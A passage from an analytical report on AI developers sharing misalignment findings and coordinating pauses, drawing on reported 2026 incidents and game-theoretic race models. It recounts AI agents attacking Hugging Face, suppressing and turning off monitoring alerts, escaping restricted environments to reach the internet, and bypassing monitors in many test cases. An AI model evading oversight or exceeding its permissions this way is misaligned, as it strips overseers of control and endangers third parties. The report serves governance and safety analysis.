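The six cases OpenAI released on 16 September included models moving files onto the open internet without permission. On 25 September the company disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with several US government websites, two of them run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, though it did not consider any of these interactions a breach. In early October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California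 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This finding is the most useful to competitors, since they also use agents internally and rely on software to monitor them.

The published cases are a small part of what the companies have seen. Around the end of September, Mother Jones relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models had bypassed monitors or other safeguards. Most came from safety tests designed to provoke such behaviour, so they are misalignment findings and not incidents in the sense used here. None was known to have caused tangible harm, and many may be near-duplicates. Neither company could usefully publish tens of thousands of transcripts, but without an account of how many distinct faults they represent, competitors can't tell whether the six published cases were typical,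 the worst, or just the easiest to explain.

### What legal exposure does to candour

Officials began asking questions soon after the attack. In early August Pennsylvania's Attorney General announced that the office was joining a coalition of 15 states demanding information from OpenAI (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California served the company with an investigative subpoena in October and sued it on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance.

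According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The figure is a count of losses of control, not of confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

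Competitors learned from the lawsuit that OpenAI has dozens of unpublished cases, but it gave almost no detail, so they do not know what the models did or whether other models might do the same. Dye's account of disclosure suggests that OpenAI may therefore face more pressure to explain the remaining cases, while its rivals, whose totals nobody has published, face less.

The case also gives other developers a reason to publish less. California drew on OpenAI's own disclosures, including the October report on monitoring, and cited the November study of monitorability by Wang, Low and colleagues. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's published list of missed warning signs helps the state argue this. OpenAI complains that California has singled it out over a problem that every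 major AI company has identified.

But OpenAI's candour was only part of the reason it was sued. About 700 of its agents attacked another company for two and a half days, which would probably have led to a lawsuit whatever OpenAI published afterwards. California also accuses OpenAI of saying too little, alleging that it misled the public about safety, stonewalled the investigation and discouraged employees from speaking up. Publishing all 80 cases would have weakened that part of the lawsuit but strengthened the claim that OpenAI's testing was unsafe.

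The fines alone would be a weak deterrent. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 cases as a single violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger total. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and wants the court to order changes to how it operates, either of which could cost far more.

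Keeping a report secret gives a company limited legal protection, because a subpoena can reach unpublished reports. A company reduces its legal risk more by never creating the record, for example by searching fewer transcripts or not writing down what staff suspect. That would harm sharing more than delayed publication would. Anthropic's breaches came to light only because it searched 141,006 runs without knowing whether it would find anything, and its search probably led Irregular to warn the others. A developer that expected every discovery to become evidence against it might not have run that search.

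OpenAI kept publishing after the 15 states demanded information, releasing its technical report, the six cases in September, the October report on monitoring and the November study. All of this came before California sued, and a lawsuit that uses such publications as evidence is a stronger deterrent than a demand for information. Courts could weaken that deterrent by treating prompt disclosure as a sign of care, but California's case is less than three weeks old and no judge has addressed the question.

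## Has any developer held back because of a rival's findings?

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and that search probably prompted Irregular to warn its customers. Searching and warning are small steps compared with delaying a model, and there is much less evidence that a rival's finding has led any company to do that. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed making such delays routine through coordinated pausing, in which all developers stop related work when one developer's model fails a test.

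### How coordinated pausing would work

Felstead summarises the scheme in five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. Researchers study the capability while work is on hold, and the developers put safety precautions in place.
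5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett designed the scheme for tests of what a model can do, for which a pass mark is fairly easy to set. A blackmail rate depends heavily on how testers word the scenario, so developers would have to agree in advance on the scenario and the rate that counts as failure. They would also have to agree on which models are similar enough to the failing one that work on them should stop too.

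The scheme has four versions, which differ in what would make a developer pause.

| Version | Why a developer would pause | Nearest case in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure, with no commitment | The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic chose for themselves |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers, who hire a third party to run the tests and tell one another about failures | None known |
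| Mutual auditor | Each developer's own contract with the same auditor, who tells the others when one developer's model fails | METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic but can't make either pause |
| Pausing requirements | A law or regulation | The export controls that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June |

An auditor who notified every developer at once would act like the mediator in the electronic mail game. If the contracts were public, each developer would also know that the others had promised to stop. Felstead thinks a pausing agreement carries considerable risk under competition law, and that using a mutual auditor who applies objective tests would be somewhat easier to defend.

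OpenAI and one rival held back in July 2026 after OpenAI's agents caused a breach, which was more serious than a failed test. Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, adds that OpenAI slowed its broader development and paused work on Astra. Rivals learned of the failure on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests. Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have stopped anything in response.

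OpenAI alone decided when to resume. It restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later. Under coordinated pausing, its rivals would have paused too, and all of them would have had to meet a safety threshold before resuming.

### Who held back in 2026, and why

Developers held something back at least ten times in 2026.

| Developer | What it held back | What prompted it |
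|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its Mythos model, from February to June | Its own judgement |
| Anthropic | Public access to two models, June | A government order |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests, from 23 July | OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models, for two weeks in the summer | Its own agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks in the summer | Its own incidents, which it found after OpenAI's disclosure |
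| Meta | A Muse model, by mid-September | Its own safety and security concerns |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | Its own model's unauthorised internet access |
| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | Concerns raised by its own researchers |
| Anthropic | The start of training for its next model, from November to at least January | Its own wish for stronger security and alignment |
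| Anthropic | General release of new advanced models, November | Its own safeguards, which it wanted to improve first |

None of these companies said its decision depended on what its rivals did. All the pauses were unilateral in the sense used here, except the withdrawal the government ordered.

The companies themselves gave most of the reasons in the table, and they may have left out pressure from regulators, investors or their own staff. For example, Anthropic faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community when it announced its delay on 30 November, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). A company can also describe a delay as a safety measure when the product isn't ready.

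A rival's finding clearly prompted one of the ten decisions, Anthropic's halt to its cybersecurity tests. The halt was also one of the least disruptive decisions, because it delayed no product. Anthropic could see at once that the finding might apply to its own tests, because they resembled OpenAI's.

The finding also contributed to Anthropic's pause of higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Anthropic announced the pause on 31 August, after its search had found breaches of its own. This is the shorter route from a finding to restraint, in which a developer responds to problems in its own models. Nobody can tell whether Anthropic would have paused any training if its search had found nothing.

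The case that a rival influenced the November delay rests on what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written two months earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Few executives have so openly cited a competitor's incident as a reason to change course. Amodei called it a mistake to dismiss the attack as one company's failure and wanted every frontier developer to act as if it had happened to them.

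However, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said in November that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Both statements can be true, since the attack may have convinced him that the whole industry should slow down without being his reason for delaying a particular training run. By then Anthropic had also had breaches of its own, so their effect cannot be separated from that of OpenAI's incident.

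### Does catching a model persuade its developer to stop?

In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024), Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued that a developer might keep using a model even after catching it trying to escape, because people would disagree about what the behaviour meant, stopping would be expensive, and competitors would be close behind. If he is right, a rival's finding would probably persuade a developer even less, because it concerns somebody else's model.

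OpenAI responded to its own evidence more than Shlegeris's argument might suggest. It paused training in the summer, after the Hugging Face attack, and again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. On 28 September it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. This is the clearest public case of a developer withholding a finished model because of a misalignment finding.

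OpenAI spent the September pause mainly on containment. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It concluded that agents had no route to the internet they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This makes another escape less likely without reducing a model's inclination to attempt one.

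Shlegeris also had much more capable models in mind, whose developer would lose far more by stopping. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 interrupted training and postponed one release, but its existing products stayed on sale, so the pauses are weak evidence about what a company would do if it had to withdraw the model that earned most of its money.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not say so publicly until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had paused only because OpenAI had, and that relied on public statements, would have held back alone for about three weeks.

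### What employees and executives asked of one another

Executives and employees have called for a joint slowdown more often than their companies have acted on a rival's finding. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories include Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and a senior safety researcher at Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026).

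According to the text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing down deliberately, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, went further, writing "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down."

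Because the names were public, the statement made it common knowledge that senior people at four rival developers worried about the pace and blamed competition for it. But their employers had made no commitment, and the tools the signatories asked for did not yet exist.

In Amodei's September essay, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, and called on governments to require the same of them. But Amodei wrote that limiting the speed of progress would need coordination among companies in democratic countries, and that some forms of that coordination would need government support because of legal obstacles. Agreements with authoritarian countries would need talks between governments.

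NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei favoured checkpoints over an open-ended pause. Under these checkpoints, a developer whose model reached a set level of capability could not advance or sell it without evidence of specific safety properties. This resembles coordinated pausing, but a failure at one company would not stop work at the others.

Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis endorsed variations of Amodei's proposal within hours. Like Alder's promise to hold back, their endorsements are weak evidence of what they would do. OpenAI's pledge to admit embedded evaluators was stronger evidence because it required the company to give outsiders access to its systems. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi credits both companies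 for this but finds that neither has delivered the full access it promised.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, publicly disagreed with Amodei three days after his essay. ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own delay of a Muse model over safety and security. His position is coherent, since a developer that acts on its own evidence does not need an agreement. But it also gave every rival reason to think Meta might not join one. After 15 September, a developer willing to hold back only if all its main competitors did would have less reason to expect them to do so.

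Other critics thought Amodei wanted to bind his competitors for commercial reasons. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that a constraint Anthropic puts on itself becomes a competitive advantage only if the state also imposes it on everyone else. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* raises the "moat-digging" objection on behalf of start-ups. Amodei had written that regulating all American frontier companies would be the most effective method because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma supports that reasoning, but a company trying to burden its rivals would also want such regulation.

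The suspicion matters because a rival that distrusts the motive may also discount the finding. Amodei warned that a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable might take over the internet within six to twelve months. Il Foglio objected that OpenAI's agents were taking part in a hacking test with safeguards deliberately switched off, and that Amodei had not explained how he reached his forecast. Both sides accept roughly the same account of the attack but disagree about whether models that behaved this way in a hacking test would do so elsewhere, and whether training will reduce the behaviour before capabilities grow.

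### What Anthropic did alone in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and to build computing systems that better protect its models from theft. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

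Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants lawmakers to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference of 46 to 76 days roughly measures how much more restraint Anthropic supports for everyone than it will take on alone. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei described the 14-day period as an experiment that Anthropic may lengthen.

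Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay later the same day. They proposed shared safety standards for more powerful models and evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a matching delay.

Anthropic's decision looks like the case in which Alder holds back first and lets Birch see it, except that a rival would have trouble confirming that Anthropic held back. The sceptical technology blog Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training start. The blog accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company's share prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's researchers inside Anthropic could probably check the dates.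 Amodei's September essay gave verifying such commitments as a main reason for letting them in.

Anthropic's terms also give rivals little reason to join in. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its progress on safety and security fell short by January, but he did not offer to extend it if OpenAI or Google also waited. Anthropic could therefore start again in January whether or not a rival had stopped in December.

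The delay may have hurt Anthropic less than developers usually fear. Its shares rose about 7% that morning, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason. But Amodei described Anthropic's holds on releases as costly, and he had earlier written that keeping Mythos back for four months probably gave up a significant part of the company's lead.

Amodei still opposes a full pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise depends only on Anthropic's judgement, and he does not say what evidence would change his mind. thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant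 party joined. If he clearly said yes, competitors would learn that the main obstacle was China's absence, not the pause itself.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project proposes that American developers stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that they are serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the developers would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead. The plan relies on the pause being visible enough to change China's expectations, and the American lead would shrink during the negotiations.

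### Rules that depend on who is ahead

Some written policies make restraint depend on competitors, mostly by setting conditions for ending it. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to news reports at the time, including Semafor's, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

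Suppose Alder adopts such a rule, counts three months as a significant lead, and is five months ahead of Birch. If Birch keeps working, Alder can resume after two months, when its lead has shrunk to three. If Birch pauses too, Alder's lead stays at five months and it has to keep waiting. If Alder were only two months ahead, the rule wouldn't require it to pause.

Only one company can be in the lead, so this rule would bind at most one developer even if all of them adopted it, and none when the race was closest. Anthropic was widely seen as at or near the front in November, so its delay does not show whether it would also hold back if it were in second place.

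OpenAI's charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Felstead points out that OpenAI has set no criteria for recognising a qualifying project or deciding that it is close. The charter gives only an example of a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Anthropic therefore can't predict whether OpenAI would ever consider the condition met.

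According to the blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic's first slowdown pledge was also conditional, applying only if every rival did the same. In June the blog dismissed it as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep. In the assurance game such a promise has some value, because a willing rival then knows it would not be holding back alone. But when a pledge requires every rival to join, the least willing one decides whether it takes effect.

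### Exchanging if-then plans

A developer deciding whether to wait would like to know what its rivals will do if their own tests go badly. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) reports that the main safety policies give only part of the answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published the capability levels that trigger stricter safeguards, and have named the bodies that decide and the documents those bodies need. They disclose much less about how the decision-makers would weigh the evidence and the costs once a model reaches one of those levels.

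The policies also focus on each company's own models and treat hazards separately. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but fails to improve itself. No one would be sure how serious the situation was, and existing policies include no explicit response to it. In an emergency, developers would be discussing such cases for the first time or acting without knowing one another's reasoning. Mengesha also cites an Anthropic provision that lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. Rivals can at least plan around this condition, but it only loosens restraint.

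Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority, where developers would share their response plans before an incident. An independent panel would write a library of scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file an if-then plan listing what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and revise the scenarios after drills and real incidents. The scenarios would be public, but access to the plans could be limited to the participants and the authority.

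For example, before July 2026 Alder might have filed a plan for what it would do if a competitor reported that its agents had escaped a test and attacked a real company. Alder would stop similar tests within a day, search its own records within two weeks and tell the registry what it found. Birch could have filed the same plan or a weaker one. Each would have known in advance what the other intended to do, and a developer that did nothing would have visibly broken its commitment. In fact, Anthropic voluntarily responded in much this way, while Google and Meta seem to have learned of their cases from Irregular.

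Because plans take little effort to write, Mengesha suggests attaching consequences to them. Developers with better plans might get lighter regulation, access to public computing power or government contracts. They might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their trigger was met. The bond would work like the liability Musk proposed for ignoring a rival's warning. If Alder accepts the evidence, a bond worth more than 1 makes holding its better choice whatever Birch does. If Alder rejects the evidence, the bond must be worth more than 2, because releasing alone would otherwise bring in at least as much as the 4 it gets when both hold. A large enough bond could therefore restrain a developer that did not believe a rival's finding, as long as someone else decided whether the trigger had been met.

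Developers have reasons to resist sharing precise plans for delaying a model. A precise plan limits what managers can do later, and Mengesha argues that vagueness helps companies negotiate with regulators and competitors. A trigger that fires too easily costs money and discredits the plan, while one that rarely fires lets harm build up unnoticed. Competitors also can't safely exchange such plans under competition law without some protection, because the plans reveal future conduct. Mengesha nevertheless expects openness could improve coordination substantially, even if the plans were not legally binding.

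## Could sharing findings make the race more dangerous?

A company that publishes a misalignment finding may also reveal how capable its model is. Competitors might respond by holding back, but in some models of technology races, competitors take more risks once they know how close they are to one another.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

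A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and everyone gets 0 after a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the safety level each team would choose if no team could do better by changing its own level alone. These levels depend on what the teams know. Suppose Alder and Birch, the invented developers, have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

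- **Neither knows any capability, even its own.** Each has an even chance of winning, and cutting safety would add as much risk as advantage. Both choose complete safety, and Alder wins without a disaster.
- **Each knows only its own.** Each sets its safety level at half its capability, so a weaker company takes more risk. Alder chooses 0.75 and wins, with a 25% chance of disaster.
- **Each knows both.** Alder cuts its safety to 0.3, the size of its lead. Birch could then draw level only by abandoning safety altogether, which would make a disaster certain. Alder wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

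Knowing a rival's capability can also make the race safer. If Alder were at 1.8 and Birch at 0.6, Birch couldn't catch up even by taking no precautions, so Alder could choose complete safety. If Alder knew only its own capability, it would accept a 10% risk. But averaged over all their possible capabilities, the chance of disaster is 0% when they know neither capability, 33% when each knows only its own and 42% when each knows both.

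Companies that know only their own capability can run a greater risk than they would under full openness. With *µ* and *e* both at 0.5, the three averages are 50%, 78% and 67%, and the 78% is for companies that know only their own capability.

### When openness lowers the risk

The team with the highest score always wins this race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states developing a dangerous military technology. If their scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

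e^(*m k*₁) / (e^(*m k*₁) + e^(*m k*₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and *m* measures how decisive the race is. A state that leads by 0.2 wins about 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and 88% when *m* is 10.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared the same three levels of information. Knowing nothing was always at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability. When states also learned a rival's capability, those that found a wide gap competed less, while those that found a narrow one cut safety drastically. In their main example, public information was more dangerous than private information when *m*, the decisiveness of the race, was above 6. It was safer when *m* was below 6, because cutting corners in a less decisive race gains a state little, even against a close rival.

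They illustrate the dangers of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and America built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Their example of the dangers of openness is the 1957 launch of the Sputnik satellite, which revealed Soviet progress and pushed the United States to speed up its own programme. These examples illustrate the model but don't test it.

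*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a laboratory game to test whether players choosing between safe and unsafe development respond mainly to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or the state of the race. As its title indicates, falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices. Executives may behave differently because they answer to boards and regulators.

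It isn't clear how decisive the race between frontier developers is. If customers can easily switch to a rival's model, a small lead may not be worth much. But if AI systems begin to do most AI research, a small lead could grow quickly, and revealing who is ahead would become more dangerous.

### Information about a danger everyone faces

In both models, the racers already know how dangerous it is to neglect safety but may not know who is ahead. Every developer can learn from a misalignment finding that its precautions are less effective than it thought.

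Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied a danger of this shared kind. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes:

- If the hazard is low, the firms race.
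- If it is intermediate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If it is high, racing forever no longer pays, even against a rival that always races.

With the values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, the hazard is low below 0.5 per unit of model time and high above 1. They assume that both firms know the hazard. If a shared finding raised both firms' estimates from 0.4 to 0.7, restraint would become possible but not certain, as in the assurance game.

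*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about races that have already begun. In a simplified version of its argument, whoever deploys first has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each company *D*, and otherwise wins the whole prize, *P*. Deploying first is worth 0.7*P* − 0.3*D*, while letting the rival go first is worth −0.3*D*. The difference is 0.7*P*, however large *D* is. Tan concludes that greater danger does not slow the race and that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", will not deter developers.

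The argument depends on Birch deploying if Alder waits. If Birch would also wait, Alder could avoid the 0.3*D* by holding back, and that term would no longer cancel out. Tan also assumes that the winner takes almost everything. OpenAI's quick return to training after the Hugging Face attack fits his prediction, but Anthropic's November decision to delay its next model without a matching promise from any rival fits it less well.

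Fudenberg and Koh also find that knowing about a rival's internal models can help both firms hold back. If new models stay hidden for a time *L* before release, a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. With an intermediate hazard, restraint lasts only if *L* is short enough. In Armstrong and colleagues' analysis, teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to one another later, so they can use information only to decide how much safety to cut. Real developers can respond, although training a new model takes months.

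Transparency can also make firms reluctant to stop first. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can't restart once they stop. If each can quickly see whether its rival has stopped, each has a reason to wait for the other to stop first. When the firms only partly trust one another, better monitoring can at first make an early stop harder to achieve, but still better monitoring makes it possible again.

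### Findings that reveal both

Some misalignment findings reveal more than others about which developer is ahead, depending on the test and the model. Competitors learned little about capability from the blackmail rates Anthropic published in 2025, because customers could already use the models and the scenarios did not require much skill. A test of whether a model can hide sabotage from a monitor reveals more, since the model has to be good at the sabotage to succeed.

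Incidents involving unreleased models reveal even more. When OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, competitors learned that its agents had misbehaved and that an unreleased model had helped break into a well-defended technology company. Anthropic's account of its own breaches showed that it had an unreleased research model able to reach a real target, though it also showed, reassuringly, that the model stopped.

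METR's November report on the speed of development at Anthropic, by contrast, was almost entirely about who is ahead. In a one-off, highly decisive race, such a report could lead competitors to cut back on safety. If competitors can respond to each other over time, the report could instead help them agree on a pace.

### False reassurance

A clean test result can make a race more dangerous by leading developers to underestimate the hazard. Suppose Alder and Birch both put the hazard at 0.7 and are holding back together. Alder publishes a test in which its new model does nothing wrong, and both lower their estimates to 0.4. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, they would then race. If the lower estimate is right, they have lost little, but if the model behaved well only because it detected the test, racing exposes them to a danger they had been avoiding.

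Birch may also infer from the clean result that Alder is about to release its model. Birch then has less reason to expect Alder to hold back, even if Birch doesn't believe the result.

Among exchanges between developers and assessors, the closest documented example of unjustified reassurance is Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR thought the report's reassuring conclusion was poorly supported. A competitor that took the report at face value would have been more reassured than the evidence justified, but the episode doesn't show that any competitor released a model sooner because of it.

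### Teaching a rival how to train

Explaining a fault often means explaining the training that produced it. If Alder reports that its model learned to cheat while practising week-long software projects, Birch learns about that training method and may copy it. Work on a remedy can be just as useful to a competitor.

Safety research can make models more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers they prefer. The method began as a safety technique but also improved models' performance. However, this example involves the spread of a method, not a misalignment finding.

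The dispute over GPT-6 Astra is a closer example. When competitors learned why Astra might be harder to monitor, they also learned that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its main product. Public studies had already shown that the technique saves computing power, but a leading company's use of it may have convinced others that it works at scale. It is unclear whether any competitor copied it for that reason.

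### When only one company has the fault

A finding may give competitors an advantage if it applies to only one model. Suppose Alder discloses a fault, and Birch runs the same test and doesn't find it in its own model. Birch then has no reason to hold back. Alder expects Birch to release and would lose customers to it by holding back, so unless the danger is very severe, Alder releases a model it knows is faulty.

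In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the effect on overall danger depends on which company the fault slows down. When Alder's capability is 1.5, Birch's is 1.2 and both know it, the chance of disaster is 70%. If fixing the fault lowers Alder's capability by 0.2, its lead shrinks to 0.1 and the chance rises to 90%. If the fault is Birch's and fixing it lowers Birch's capability by 0.2, Alder's lead grows to 0.5 and the chance falls to 50%.

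*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of competition between states, finds that a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival does not use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. A leader that pauses to fix its own model could give the laggard time to catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, though, a leader may pause in order to let the laggard catch up, because both firms can then hold back if the hazard is high enough.

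The summer of 2026 is a partial example. Most of OpenAI's rivals appear to have carried on while it interrupted training after the Hugging Face attack. They benefited from any time OpenAI lost, but that is different from speeding up because of the finding. Some had also had incidents of their own, so the problem was not unique to OpenAI.

### Ways to limit the harm

A developer can redact its findings, publishing the prompt and the rate of misbehaviour but leaving out the model's name, its scores on difficult tasks and the details of its training. This works best for propensity evaluations, which mainly measure what a model tends to do. But competitors trying to judge the danger also need to know how likely the model was to succeed, which is often what a developer most wants to hide.

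A company reveals less about its capabilities if it waits to share findings until the model is on sale, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their 2025 tests. By then the findings can no longer influence the decision to release it. Waiting also lengthens the period in which rivals can't see each other's internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten that period by tracking internal research. An evaluator could report, without publishing the model's scores, that a company had kept to an agreed pace.

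If Alder shares a test instead of its results, Birch can run the test on its own model and find that model's faults without learning anything about Alder's. Anthropic's release of Petri makes this possible. However, *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on exchanges between government AI safety institutes, warns that many tests need special methods to bring out dangerous capabilities, and that sharing those methods could help people misuse models. Blackmail scenarios carry less of this risk than tests of hacking or biology. A busy competitor also has less reason to run a test that comes without results.

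When companies share fixes along with faults, each company that adopts a fix gives up less speed for the same safety. Suppose a shared fix halves the speed a company loses for each unit of safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the average chance of disaster when both companies know both capabilities then falls from 42% to 23%. That is also below the 33% they would face without the fix if each knew only its own capability. The 23% already accounts for companies using part of the fix's benefit to go faster.

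A fix can still help a competitor sell its model sooner, so the leading developer may want something in return. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one risky technology. Some fixes reveal so little that the leader can share them without asking for anything in return. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for locks on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, because the early devices were simple enough to explain without exposing weapons secrets.

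Sharing may also reduce the hostility that makes the race dangerous. Felstead uses Armstrong and colleagues' result on enmity to argue that collaboration would make AI companies safer. In the same example, revealing both companies' capabilities would raise the average risk from 33% to 42% if enmity stayed at 1. If the exchange also lowered enmity below about 0.76, the average risk would fall below 33%.

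## Has shared evidence of danger restrained rivals in other fields?

Scientists and companies in other fields have also learned that their work might endanger everyone, and some of them agreed to hold back together. Few of these cases went through all six steps from a finding to joint restraint, and in those that did, the people involved had reasons to hold back besides the evidence.

### Recombinant DNA

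In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and multiply the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of them harmful. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger, and a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg answered with a public letter. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

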